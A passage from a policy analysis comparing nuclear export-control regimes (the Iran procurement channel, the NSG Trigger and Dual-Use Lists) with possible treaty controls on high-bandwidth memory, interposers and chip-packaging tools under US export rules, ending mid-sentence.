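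Delay was probably a minor problem. Proposals took 50 calendar days on average, well under the four months that Britain advises for Trigger List assurances. Albright and Stricker thought the review was too fast. Officials told them that each national agency typically had one to five days to check a buyer, and many Iranian companies had links to the military.

The checks on dual-use goods were weaker than the approval process. By mid-2017, according to Albright and Stricker, no country had reported verifying an end use in Iran. They wanted other governments to be able to make verification visits, because an exporting country might have little interest in finding that its own customer had cheated. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, pointed out that at an earlier stage the exporting country decided whether an item met the specifications for review, and nobody else verified the decision.

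There is little public evidence that Iran used these gaps for nuclear purchases. The United Nations (2021) had received no information about nuclear-related transfers outside the rules in the preceding six months. But it relied largely on what governments chose to report, so this is weak evidence that none took place.

### How the channel ended

Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), it then enriched uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent, and accumulated nearly 50 times the enriched uranium the deal allowed. The working group kept meeting and had met 99 times by May 2025, when it had no proposals to review, according to Sekeris's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025).

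On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany told the Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance". This started the "snapback" procedure. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief, the old sanctions would return and the procurement channel would close. Snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto, because any permanent member could block a resolution to keep the relief. The Council had adopted no such resolution by 27 September.

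China, Russia and Iran called the snapback void and said that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The channel ended either way, but governments that accept the snapback apply the earlier UN sanctions, while China and Russia say that no UN sanctions remain.

The returning sanctions included a panel of experts to monitor them, but the Council could not agree on its members. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The United States is seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The NSG guidelines still apply to exports from Russia and China because both belong to the group.

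### Restricting an item or requiring its declaration

A restricted sale needs a decision, and in the Iran channel one objection could block it, whereas a declared sale can go ahead while governments argue. According to the United Nations, the Council received no new proposals for Iran in the first half of 2024 but 14 notifications of sales that needed no approval. This does not prove that declaration rules are more durable, because the early reactor notifications concerned Russia's work at the Bushehr power station, a state-backed project that was probably less exposed to US sanctions than a private toolmaker.

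Declarations can also show how much a country has bought in total. The NSG's notices cover refused sales, so they do not show how many machines a buyer has obtained from suppliers that approved the sale. The joint office for Iraq would have had that figure.

The two approaches differ in what an inspector has to prove. The inspector needs evidence of misuse if a buyer has only promised to use a lathe peacefully, but if the buyer must declare every such lathe, an undeclared one is a violation regardless of its use. The rules for Iraq used the declaration approach, but they also gave inspectors the right to search for undeclared lathes. The Additional Protocol is much less useful for dual-use goods, because failing to report a lathe doesn't break any of its export rules.

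A declaration requirement has little effect on a country that reports all its purchases and later leaves the agreement. Albright and Stricker feared that Iran might stockpile goods so that it could expand its nuclear program rapidly if the deal collapsed. Inspectors with complete records would know the size of the stockpile, but only a limit on sales could keep it small.

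## Could high-bandwidth memory be listed as an item made for AI?

An AI treaty modelled on the Trigger List would start with goods made for AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) looks like the strongest candidate among packaging items because, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, all the leading accelerators for generative AI use it. But the nuclear rules' "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) test depends on what the maker built the item for, so being indispensable is not enough. The Zangger Committee dropped infrared analysers for this reason, even though heavy water plants use them.

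The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has no rules on AI chips, and the published draft treaty leaves its definitions to an annex. Applying the EDP test to HBM therefore requires replacing "special fissionable material" with another term. One option is AI itself, which would make the test "made for AI". Another is the kind of processor that HBM serves, which would make it "made for high-bandwidth processors".

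### Where HBM goes

HBM did not begin as an AI product. AI Frontiers reports that SK hynix developed it with AMD and produced the first HBM chip in December 2013, and that the first product to use it was AMD's Fiji, a 2015 graphics processor sold mainly for video games. Nvidia announced a data-centre processor with HBM, the Tesla P100, in April 2016.

AI companies now drive the memory market. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that ordinary memory prices rose 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and attributes much of the increase to manufacturers switching production to HBM.

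HBM still has other uses:

- **Supercomputers.** Japan's Fugaku, built for general scientific work, runs on processors with HBM2. In December 2024, The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* predicted that China's next few top-end supercomputers would almost certainly use HBM too. Micron promotes its HBM4 for scientific simulation as well as AI.
- **Networking.** Some router chips, such as Broadcom's Jericho2, use HBM to hold data packets that are waiting to be sent.
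- **Reprogrammable chips.** Makers of field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the customer can reconfigure, sell versions with HBM for jobs such as network processing.

AI probably accounts for a large majority of HBM sales, but its exact share is hard to give because published market figures usually divide sales by manufacturer rather than by use. Even a 95 percent share would not settle whether HBM meets the EDP test, which concerns an item's design rather than its sales.

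### "Made for AI" or "made for high-bandwidth processors"

Most HBM would fail a "made for AI" test. Manufacturers build it to a common industry standard, and an early version of that standard, from the standards body JEDEC, describes the memory as optimized for high-bandwidth operation. A stack that meets the standard can go into an accelerator or a router chip, so an official could not tell from its design which use it was made for. In the earlier example, an official could tell the frequency changers apart by their design because the manufacturer made one version for milling spindles and another for centrifuge motors.

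A memory maker could adapt a stack to one customer's accelerator, for instance by putting that customer's circuits in the base die, the logic chip at the bottom. A regulator would have good grounds to call that stack "prepared" for AI. But a test that covered only customised stacks would be of little use, because accelerator designers can also use standard ones.

The buyer's purpose doesn't help much either, because supercomputers built for climate or physics research often use the same accelerators as AI data centres. Their owners can train AI models on them without changing the hardware. A buyer could honestly say its HBM was for science and still have a machine suited to AI.

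"Made for high-bandwidth processors" is a much better test than "made for AI". HBM has over a thousand data connections, packed too closely for an ordinary circuit board to carry, so it is of little use except beside a processor in the same package. An inspector can see this from the product itself. The test would also cover memory for routers and scientific machines, but the nuclear test is similarly broad and covers parts for civil power stations.

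The difficulty is deciding what counts as a high-bandwidth processor. A gaming graphics card also moves data quickly, and its memory, GDDR, is made for it. Few people would want a treaty to treat every gaming card's memory like a centrifuge rotor. Drafters could exclude GDDR by name, but a new kind of memory would raise the question again. Eventually they would have to say how much bandwidth is "high", and that threshold would then mostly determine which memory is listed.

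### The US definition

The United States went straight to a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the office that runs US dual-use export controls, added HBM to the US control list in December 2024. The entry, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

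Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the package or stack (mm²)

If the stack is inside a memory package, the exporter uses the bandwidth and area of the whole package. The entry's definition doesn't refer to AI. It applies whether or not the memory follows the JEDEC standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by changing a few details and renaming the product.

The bureau explained that it divided bandwidth by area because a limit on bandwidth alone would let a chip designer use more, smaller stacks, each under the limit, at little extra cost. Dividing by area removes most of the benefit of using smaller stacks, because a stack with half the bandwidth and half the area has the same bandwidth density.

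The bureau also stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The threshold was therefore a way to describe HBM as a class, not to separate advanced stacks from older ones.

### What the threshold separates

Bandwidth figures are easy to find, but the rule does not give stack areas, and The Next Platform said it did not know which ones the bureau had used. Readers can still calculate from the bandwidth how large each product would have to be to escape the control.

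An HBM2 stack has 1,024 data connections, which carry 256 gigabytes per second in total at 2 gigabits per second each. At the threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, the stack is controlled if its area is smaller than 128 square millimetres. Micron says its HBM3E carries more than 1,200 gigabytes per second. That stack would have to cover more than 600 square millimetres, a square about 25 millimetres on each side, for its bandwidth density to fall to the threshold.

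The last column of the table uses an assumed area of 100 square millimetres for every HBM stack, which is a round number, not a measurement. For GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, it uses an assumed package size of 12 by 14 millimetres, which is common for this kind of chip. HBM4 has two rows because Micron's product is faster than the 2,000 gigabytes per second that All About Circuits reports for the standard.

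| Memory | Bandwidth per stack or chip (GB/s) | Controlled if smaller than (mm²) | Approximate density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7, fastest the standard allows | 192 | 96 | 1.1 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 128 | 2.6 |
| HBM3E, Micron | 1,200 | 600 | 12 |
| HBM4, standard | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| HBM4, Micron | 2,800 | 1,400 | 28 |

The assumed area matters little for the newer products, and only HBM2 is close to the threshold. Even if an HBM3E stack were twice as large as assumed, its density would be 6, three times the threshold.

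The threshold thus separates HBM from conventional memory, and few products seem to fall near it. This is an advantage over many entries on the Dual-Use List. Iran could buy goods just below the nuclear thresholds because manufacturers sell machine tools and alloys at almost every level of performance. A buyer who wants memory just below 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre would probably have to settle for graphics memory. Some less demanding AI chips use it, but they have much less bandwidth as a result.

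HBM stacks for AI and for other uses are both controlled under the density threshold, because a stack for a router has the same density as one for an accelerator.

The definition is also somewhat unclear about measurement. For processors, the US rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims. For memory, it does not specify whether to use the speed a stack was designed for or the speed the seller has set. The NSG had to address the same problem with frequency changers whose software limits their output. A treaty could avoid it by using the maximum design speed. It could also require using the area of the stack itself, so that a larger package would not lower the calculated bandwidth density.

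### The exception for older HBM

The rule requires a licence to send controlled HBM to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The bureau presumes that it will refuse licences for shipments to companies based there, but approve them for shipments to a foreign company's operations there, such as a South Korean firm's plant in China.

In the regulation, the countrywide control on HBM begins at a density of 2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some sales without a licence if the density is below 3.3. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* incorrectly gives 3.3 as the point at which the control begins.

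US officials told CSIS that they meant to let exports of HBM2 continue under strict checks. Their intention gives a rough test of the area assumed in the table. A stack with HBM2's bandwidth has a density between 2 and 3.3 if its area is between about 78 and 128 square millimetres. Some HBM2 may still fail to qualify, because JEDEC later raised the maximum bandwidth to 307 gigabytes per second, and a stack that fast has to be larger than 93 square millimetres to stay under 3.3.

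The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, with no distributor involved, and the exporter must send it straight to the packaging site. The site cannot be a plant in an embargoed country that also makes advanced chips. What happens next depends on who owns the packaging site:

- A site belonging to a US or allied company confirms in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the finished chips to the named designer.
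- Any other site returns the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the HBM units inside before sending the chips on to the designer.

The finished chips must also fall below the US thresholds for controlled AI chips, although a separate general licence relaxes this for some work at US and allied sites.

Suppose an exporter sends 10,000 HBM2 stacks to a packaging site in the second group, and each finished chip needs four. The exporter should get 2,500 chips back. If it gets 2,470, they contain 9,880 stacks, which leaves 120 missing, or 1.2 percent. The regulation allows a discrepancy of 1 percent, so the exporter must stop deliveries to the designer and the packaging site until it finds an explanation. If it finds none, it must report the shortfall to the bureau within 60 days.

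In the US system, a stack's density therefore determines whether it is listed, and purpose matters afterwards, because the exception depends on who is buying the stack and what they are making. The Dual-Use List follows the same order, but the US rule is stricter because a Chinese buyer of newer HBM cannot normally get a licence by showing that its purpose is harmless.

### Later changes to the US rules

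The bureau has amended the surrounding rules several times. The January 2025 and January 2026 amendments kept the threshold of 2 but made HBM a factor in how officials judge finished chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip they export is a controlled AI chip. Certain trusted companies can rebut the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule thus treats HBM as evidence of what a chip is for, similar to how the Trigger List uses physical features to check a seller's claim.

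The same amendment added memory with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs) per die to the US definition of advanced DRAM. That definition governs what companies may supply to memory factories, but not whether a stack is on the list.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license some sales of finished accelerators to China. The bureau now considers applications case by case if a chip's processing performance is below a set level and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit applies to all the memory in the package combined, regardless of area. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. An independent US laboratory must confirm the specifications before export.

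A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed the ways factories and packaging companies can rebut the presumption about AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

### Memory inside a finished chip

Entry 3A090.c usually stops covering HBM once a packaging plant joins it to a processor, because the entry excludes packages that contain both HBM and logic if their "dominant function" is processing. It does cover a stack attached to its own base die, because the base die only manages the memory's external connection.

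The package may still be controlled as a processor. The main US measure is "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is enough to be listed. A chip with a lower score can also qualify, but only if it packs its performance into a small area and its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The United States therefore applies a purpose test to some processors but not to memory.

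The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that controls on the finished product would be enough. They are enough for a powerful accelerator, because its processor puts the whole package on the list. But they can miss a package with a slow processor and a lot of memory. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* that HBM was reaching China inside packages whose processors were too weak to be controlled.

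The NSG's approach would probably catch such a package. Under General Note 3, officials would first ask whether the HBM is the package's principal element. HBM accounts for about half the cost of a normal AI chip, so it would make up most of the value of a package with a cheap processor. Officials would then have to decide whether the buyer could remove the memory intact. AI Frontiers recommends much the same test when it calls for the bureau to warn chipmakers and packaging companies about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove.

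US officials might reach a similar result by arguing that processing is not the dominant function of a package like this. But the rule does not define "dominant function", and an exporter could answer that a processor still counts as one even if it is slow.

General Note 3 has its own drawbacks. Two officials could easily disagree about how it applies to a router chip with two HBM stacks, because the memory is expensive but the chip clearly has a function of its own. Once the chip is inside a complete router, the memory is a small part of the value and the control would probably no longer apply.

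A treaty could avoid some of these judgements by counting the HBM in every package, whatever processor sits beside it. The 2026 licensing rule already uses total memory bandwidth, but its limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second would be much too high. Five HBM3E stacks at 1,200 each total 6,000, which is below the limit. A limit low enough to cover one modern stack would also cover router chips, so the drafters would need to exempt particular products, as the NSG does for superconducting magnets in medical scanners.

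### Base dies and finished interposers

A base die fits the EDP category much better than the stack it supports. Its connections have to line up with those of the memory dies above it, and it would be hard to use for anything else. If HBM is on a treaty's list, its base die could be listed as a part made specially for a listed item, like the sub-assemblies of a centrifuge's frequency changer.

The US density formula cannot define a base die that has no memory on it, because there is no memory bandwidth to measure. The definition would have to refer to the die's purpose, which an inspector could check against its layout, particularly the contacts where the memory dies attach.

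Listing base dies would matter in practice because companies ship them across borders before stacking. SK hynix, for example, gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC in Taiwan. A country that wanted to assemble HBM in secret might also prefer to import the parts separately.

The memory dies raise the same problem. Before stacking they are only DRAM, but a die with thousands of TSVs is evidently meant for a stack. An entry for these dies could start from the US figure of 3,000 TSVs per die.

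Base dies may become harder to classify if manufacturers add more computing circuits to them. A stack whose base die does substantial processing could arguably fall under the US exclusion for packages that mainly process data. A treaty could prevent this by stating that a stack counts as HBM whatever its base die can do.

Finished interposers are also made for a specific job, because their wiring has to match the processor and memory stacks that will sit on them. An interposer for one accelerator is generally useless for another, so finished interposers fit the phrase "especially designed" better than standard HBM stacks do. But interposers as a class are not specific to AI or even to HBM. Some connect several logic dies in a reprogrammable chip that has no HBM.

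An interposer should therefore be listed if its maker designed it to connect HBM to a processor. The design files would show this, and so would the finished interposer, because an HBM stack needs a dense, recognisable pattern of contacts. An interposer without those contacts would not be listed.

Defining interposers by material would be a mistake. The Nvidia package examined in TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* uses CoWoS-L, a version of TSMC's process that places small silicon bridges inside an organic layer, and Intel's EMIB does without a full interposer. An entry that covered only slabs of silicon would miss both. A limit based on how fine the wiring is would cover too much, because it would include interposers that are never used with HBM.

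An entry for finished interposers might also rarely apply. TSMC both makes the interposer and assembles the package, so in the most important supply chain the interposer rarely crosses a border on its own. The entry would matter mainly if a country that could not produce interposers tried to buy them ready-made.

### Which products belong in a top tier

HBM stacks, their base dies and interposers built for HBM could all go on a treaty's equivalent of the Trigger List, but they would not all qualify in the same way.

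| Product | Top tier? | Best definition |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stack | yes | a number: density above 2 GB/s per mm² |
| HBM base die | yes | purpose: made to control an HBM stack |
| Finished interposer or bridge | only if made to connect HBM to a processor | purpose, checked against the pattern of contacts |
| Weak processor packaged with HBM | yes, above a set amount of memory | a number: total memory bandwidth |
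| GDDR7 | no | falls below the density threshold |

Putting HBM itself in the top tier would depart from the NSG's method. Strictly, HBM is dual-use, because its makers design it for many kinds of fast processors. The argument for the top tier is that leading accelerators depend on HBM and other products use comparatively little of it. If the treaty attached very heavy conditions to that tier, makers of routers and scientific computers could fairly ask for HBM to go in the lower one.

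Adding a purpose condition to the numerical threshold would weaken the entry. The Trigger List does combine the two for graphite, where the exporting government determines whether a shipment is for a reactor. With HBM, that determination would depend largely on what the buyer said. A stack ordered for a scientific computer would be unlisted when it left the factory, but it would work equally well in an AI accelerator if the buyer changed its plans before packaging.

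## Could bonders and interposer tools be sorted by technical parameters?

A list entry could specify technical parameters for most of these machines, but those parameters seldom distinguish HBM production from other manufacturing. Makers of image sensors, flash memory, motion sensors and phone processors use similar equipment, and some need more precise machines than HBM does. A treaty could still list bonders and the etchers that cut through-silicon vias (TSVs), much as the Dual-Use List covers precise lathes. Such an entry would identify machines that can be used to make HBM, and a licensing officer would then have to consider the buyer.

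HBM is easier to define than the tools because its bandwidth density is much higher than that of other memory. The values below for HBM and civil products are rounded engineering estimates and vary between manufacturers. The US thresholds come from the regulations.

### How US rules rank chipmaking tools

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, places chipmaking tools under several entries with very different consequences. In the August 2026 text, three of them matter for packaging:

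- 3B001 covers tools for the most advanced production. Exporters need a licence to send most of them, including the etchers discussed below, to China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.
- 3B993 covers tools that help make advanced chips but also have ordinary uses. The restrictions depend mainly on who the buyer is and what it produces.
- 3B991 covers a wide range of older or less specialised equipment. Its controls exist only for anti-terrorism reasons, which by themselves do not require a licence for China.

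The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the first two categories in its December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024). It moved seven types of tool from 3B001 to 3B993 because factories making less advanced chips had long used them. It kept tools in 3B001 if companies used them only for advanced chips or had designed them specifically for those chips. Both entries define tools by their technical features, so the United States has two tiers of parameter-based control and assigns tools to a tier based on their civil use.

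A tool can also need a licence because of the factory it is going to. CSIS notes that US restrictions on making advanced chips in China often extend to every item under US export jurisdiction, listed or not. The 2024 rule rewrote the definition of advanced DRAM partly because the old one did not capture HBM. An exporter that knows its bonder is going to a Chinese HBM factory may therefore need a licence even if no control-list entry describes the bonder. This works much like the NSG's catch-all control and shares its weakness of depending on what the exporter knows.

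### Thermocompression bonders

The natural way to define a bonder is by its placement accuracy, which is how far a die can land from its intended position. The microbumps on an HBM die are tens of micrometres apart, and a thermocompression bonder for HBM places each die to within about 1 or 2 micrometres. Many ordinary flip-chip machines, which mount a chip face down on its bumps, place it to within 3 to 10 micrometres.

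A limit of 2 micrometres would exclude most of those ordinary machines, but it would cover some thermocompression bonders that assemble processors for phones and personal computers. It would also cover machines that mount lasers for fibre-optic links. These machines can be accurate to 1 micrometre or better, and they heat the part as they attach it.

Manufacturers that use mass reflow don't need such accuracy. A less precise machine sets the dies roughly in place, and when the solder melts in an oven, its surface tension pulls the bumps into line. A country that could not buy thermocompression bonders could try mass reflow, although it would have to master epoxy filling and learn to control warping.

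The closest US entry, 3B991.b.3.a, covers programmable die bonders with a placement accuracy finer than ±10 micrometres and a stage that travels more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction. They must be specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", an older term for circuits that combine several components. The term is unrelated to hybrid bonding, and exporters could argue about whether it includes an HBM stack. The next paragraph of the entry covers equipment that makes several bonds in one operation. Its examples are older machines such as tape bonders, but a thermocompression bonder also joins thousands of bumps at once.

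Both paragraphs carry only anti-terrorism controls, so it makes little practical difference which one applies. The 10-micrometre limit is also too loose to be useful in a treaty, because an HBM bonder and an ordinary phone-chip bonder would both meet it.

### Hybrid bonders

Hybrid bonding joins copper pads that can be less than 10 micrometres apart. Machines that hybrid-bond individual dies to a wafer need a placement accuracy of about 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres, roughly ten times finer than for thermocompression bonding. Today's HBM still uses microbumps, so these machines matter mostly for future generations.

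Hybrid bonders already have a civil market. Since 2022, AMD has sold gaming processors with extra memory attached by hybrid bonding. Assembling them requires about the same accuracy as hybrid-bonded HBM would, so no accuracy threshold can separate the two uses. A temperature threshold cannot either, because the heating happens later, in an ordinary furnace.

Other hybrid bonders join two whole wafers before they are cut into dies. The relevant property is overlay, the misalignment between the patterns on the two wafers. Good machines keep it to about 0.1 micrometres or less. The main customers for these bonders make phone-camera sensors and flash memory, which can require finer overlay than an HBM stack.

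Joining whole wafers is also a wasteful way to build HBM, because the manufacturer cannot leave out the bad dies. If 95 percent of the dies on each wafer work and one bad die ruins a stack, the share of good 12-layer stacks is:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

Nearly half the stacks would fail even without any bonding errors, though spare circuits in the memory would make some of them usable. A commercial producer would probably reject the method, but a secret government programme might accept the waste.

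The US list names neither kind of hybrid bonder. AI Frontiers recommends considering controls on companies that make hybrid bonding systems, and on supporting tools for overlay metrology, which measures how well layers line up, and plasma dicing, which separates dies by etching between them instead of sawing.

Existing entries nearly cover both supporting tools. Entry 3B993 covers certain instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres, but it is written for checking printed patterns. An instrument accurate to 10 nanometres could check a bond with a tolerance of 100 nanometres, so a treaty would need a much looser limit. Entry 3B991 covers equipment for working on the back of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres and then separating them, which may include some plasma dicers.

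### Etchers for through-silicon vias

The United States has gone furthest with the tools that make TSVs. A via's depth-to-width ratio is a good measure of how hard it is to etch. A hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep, about the size used in HBM, has a ratio of 10:1. Silicon interposers often have larger holes with a similar ratio, such as 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep.

Entry 3B001.c.4 covers equipment designed for TSV etching that meets three conditions together:

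- it etches silicon at more than 7 micrometres per minute;
- the depth of the holes varies by 2 percent or less across the wafer;
- it can produce a depth-to-width ratio of at least 10:1.

The bureau chose 10:1 because it believed this ratio distinguished advanced packaging from older uses of TSVs. It added the other two conditions because speed and uniformity matter in high-volume production. Image sensors often have wider, shallower vias with ratios between 1:1 and 5:1, so the entry excludes many of the etchers that make them.

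The ratio does not exclude etchers for motion sensors, the chips that detect a phone's orientation. These sensors contain deep, narrow trenches with ratios of 20:1 or more. Such an etcher falls outside the US entry only because its maker did not design it for TSVs. The entry thus combines a purpose with physical features, as the Trigger List does for mass spectrometers. A buyer could try to adapt a motion-sensor etcher for HBM.

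The speed condition leaves another gap. A machine that etches at 6.5 micrometres per minute is outside the entry, however deep and uniform its holes are. At a constant rate, it would take 7.7 minutes to etch 50 micrometres, compared with 7.1 minutes at the threshold, so a slightly slower machine could avoid the need for a licence. The entry also sets no standard test for the etching rate, which depends on the width of the holes and how much of the wafer is exposed.

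Entry 3B001.c.3 covers the "reveal" step. After grinding, a manufacturer etches the back of the wafer until the buried ends of the vias stick out. The entry contains no performance threshold and instead lists features that the machine must have:

- at least two independent radio-frequency power sources;
- at least two independent gas sources;
- a way to compensate for uneven grinding;
- a sensor that detects when the vias appear.

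An inspector can check these features easily, but a maker could ship the machine without the sensor and supply it later. The United States anticipated this and also covered specially designed components and accessories.

The US entry for plating tools, 3B001.d.1, covers tools that plate cobalt but not those that plate the copper that fills the vias. The bureau may have left copper out because copper plating is common throughout the chip industry.

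### Thinning and temporary bonding

After the vias are in place, the manufacturer glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds the back. It later releases the thinned wafer with heat, light or a mechanical pull. The machines that attach and release the carrier are called temporary bonders and debonders.

Final chip thickness does not separate HBM from ordinary products. HBM dies are about 30 to 50 micrometres thick. Flash memory dies for phones and memory cards can be just as thin, and chips that switch power in cars and appliances are often between 50 and 100 micrometres. Some image sensors have only a few micrometres of silicon, permanently attached to another wafer.

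Thickness also depends heavily on the operator. A skilled factory can grind a wafer thinner than a careless factory can on the same machine, and it can switch to a different tape, adhesive or carrier if a supplier refuses to provide one. A specification sheet would therefore be a poor guide to whether a grinder could produce HBM dies.

The US list covers specially designed equipment for processing wafers thinner than 100 micrometres, but only in 3B991. No entry names temporary bonding.

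### Interposer lithography and polishing

Interposer wiring is finer than the wiring on circuit boards but coarser than the wiring on chips. The lines on a silicon interposer are typically 0.4 to 2 micrometres wide, and those in phone packages are often 2 to 10 micrometres wide. Chip factories were already printing 1-micrometre lines in the 1980s, so an entry that covered every machine capable of making interposer wiring would include most of the world's old lithography equipment.

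The stricter US lithography entries start far beyond this level. They estimate the smallest feature a machine can print from the wavelength of its light and its numerical aperture, a measure of how widely the lens gathers light:

Smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

A machine with 365-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of 0.5 can print features down to a calculated limit of about 183 nanometres. It could print interposer wiring easily, but it falls outside the entries for conventional machines with light of 193 nanometres or longer, which require a limit of 45 nanometres or less. It would still fall under 3B991, which covers wafer lithography equipment that meets any of several conditions, including a light wavelength shorter than 400 nanometres. That entry exempts contact and proximity aligners, simpler machines that some packaging plants use for coarser patterns.

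Exposure area might work better than line width. A standard chip scanner prints an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at a time. Interposers for the largest accelerators are several times that size. A treaty could list machines that print fine lines over an unusually large area, but display makers also need large exposures, and a chip scanner can make a large interposer by joining several smaller exposures. The entry would also miss machines that make the small silicon bridges used in CoWoS-L and EMIB, because each bridge fits within a single exposure.

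Polishers are even weaker candidates for sorting by technical parameters. Hybrid bonding needs surfaces that vary in height by only a few nanometres, but achieving this depends on the pad, the polishing liquid and the operator's recipe as well as the machine. Image sensors need similar surfaces, and almost every modern chip factory owns polishers. Entry 3B991 covers some equipment for finishing wafer surfaces but exempts single-side polishing equipment, and this exemption probably applies to most of the polishers used in packaging.

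### Which tools are "significant" and "controllable"

The table compares the tools, with micrometres written as µm.

| Tool | Defining property | HBM or interposer work | Civil products | Possible substitute | US list, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermocompression bonder | placement accuracy | 1–2 µm | phone and PC processors: 2–5 µm; optical lasers: 1 µm or better | less precise bonder and an oven | 3B991 at most |
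| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder | placement accuracy | 0.1–0.2 µm | gaming processors: 0.1–0.2 µm | thermocompression bonder | not named; 3B991 at most |
| Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder | overlay | about 0.1 µm | image sensors and flash memory: 0.1 µm or better | die-to-wafer bonder | not named |
| TSV etcher | depth-to-width ratio | about 10:1 | image sensors: 1:1 to 5:1; motion sensors: 20:1 or more | motion-sensor etcher | 3B001 |
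| Thinning and temporary bonding tools | final thickness | HBM: 30–50 µm; interposers: about 100 µm | flash memory: 25–50 µm; power chips: 50–100 µm | other grinders, tapes and adhesives | 3B991 for wafers under 100 µm; temporary bonding not named |
| Interposer lithography tool | line width | 0.4–2 µm | phone packages: 2–10 µm; most chips: finer than 0.4 µm | old chip lithography machine | mostly 3B991 |
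| Polisher | variation in surface height | a few nanometres for hybrid bonding | image sensors: similar | ordinary chip polisher | probably exempt |

TSV etchers best meet the NSG's two standards for the Dual-Use List, significance and controllability. Every HBM stack needs vias, and a laboratory can test an etcher by etching a wafer, cutting through it and measuring the holes under a microscope. A treaty could start from the US entry, add a test method and drop the condition on speed.

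Thermocompression bonders are important for making today's HBM, a control would need to cover only a few suppliers, and the bonders' accuracy is easy to test. The main doubt is whether buyers could use mass reflow instead.

Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders contribute less to HBM now, but they could become essential if manufacturers move to 20 or more layers. There is a good case for listing them early, since the Dual-Use List came too late to stop Pakistan from building centrifuges. Wafer-to-wafer bonders are weaker candidates for listing because they have a large civil market and suit HBM poorly.

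Thinning is as necessary as etching, but no one can reliably tell from a specification sheet whether a thinning machine is good enough. Interposer lithography and polishing tools are too common for controls on them to achieve much. A treaty would do better to cover all of these tools with its catch-all rule.

If a treaty followed the bureau's reasoning about civil use, bonders would belong in a tier like 3B993, with restrictions that depend on the buyer. The United States currently treats bonders much more leniently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, also amends the control list, but its summary covers chips, data centres and chip packagers and doesn't mention packaging tools.

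Congress may force a wider review through the MATCH Act, a bill that would require federal agencies to report a list of "key chokepoint" chipmaking equipment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill targets equipment that China cannot yet reliably make for itself, according to TrendForce (2026). That criterion resembles the availability part of the NSG's "controllable" standard. A House committee approved the bill in April, but neither chamber had voted on it by 22 July.

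### A sample entry for bonders

The following entry, written as an illustration for this comparison, shows how a treaty might adapt the form of the Dual-Use List. No government or researcher has proposed it.

> Die bonders, as follows, and specially designed bond heads, alignment systems and positioning stages for them:
>
> a. thermocompression bonders that have a placement accuracy of 2 µm or better (less) and can press a die while heating it to 250 °C or more;
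>
> b. hybrid bonders that join individual dies to wafers or other dies without solder and have a placement accuracy of 0.2 µm or better (less).
>
> Note 1 (test): The maker joins 200 test dies at the speed that gives the best accuracy, using every correction it will supply, and measures the errors after joining. Placement accuracy is the size of the mean error plus three standard deviations, on the worse of the two horizontal axes.
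>
> Note 2 (exclusions): The entry does not cover machines that can handle only dies of 25 mm² or less, or hand-loaded machines that join fewer than 20 dies per hour.
>
> Note 3 (built-in bonders): The entry covers a bonder inside a larger production system if the bonder would meet paragraph a or b on its own.
>
> Note 4 (software): The entry covers software and keys specially designed to make an unlisted bonder meet paragraph a or b, or to improve the accuracy of a listed one.

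The 250-degree condition separates thermocompression bonders from machines that only set dies in place, because the solder in microbumps typically melts at about 220 degrees. Paragraph b has no temperature condition because hybrid bonders do not need to heat the dies.

Accuracy needs its own definition because the NSG's general one would work badly here. The guidelines published by the IAEA say that accuracy usually means the maximum deviation from the true value. Under that definition, a bonder could place 199 dies within 1 micrometre, misplace the last by 2.3, and come off the list. A formula based on all the results is harder to manipulate:

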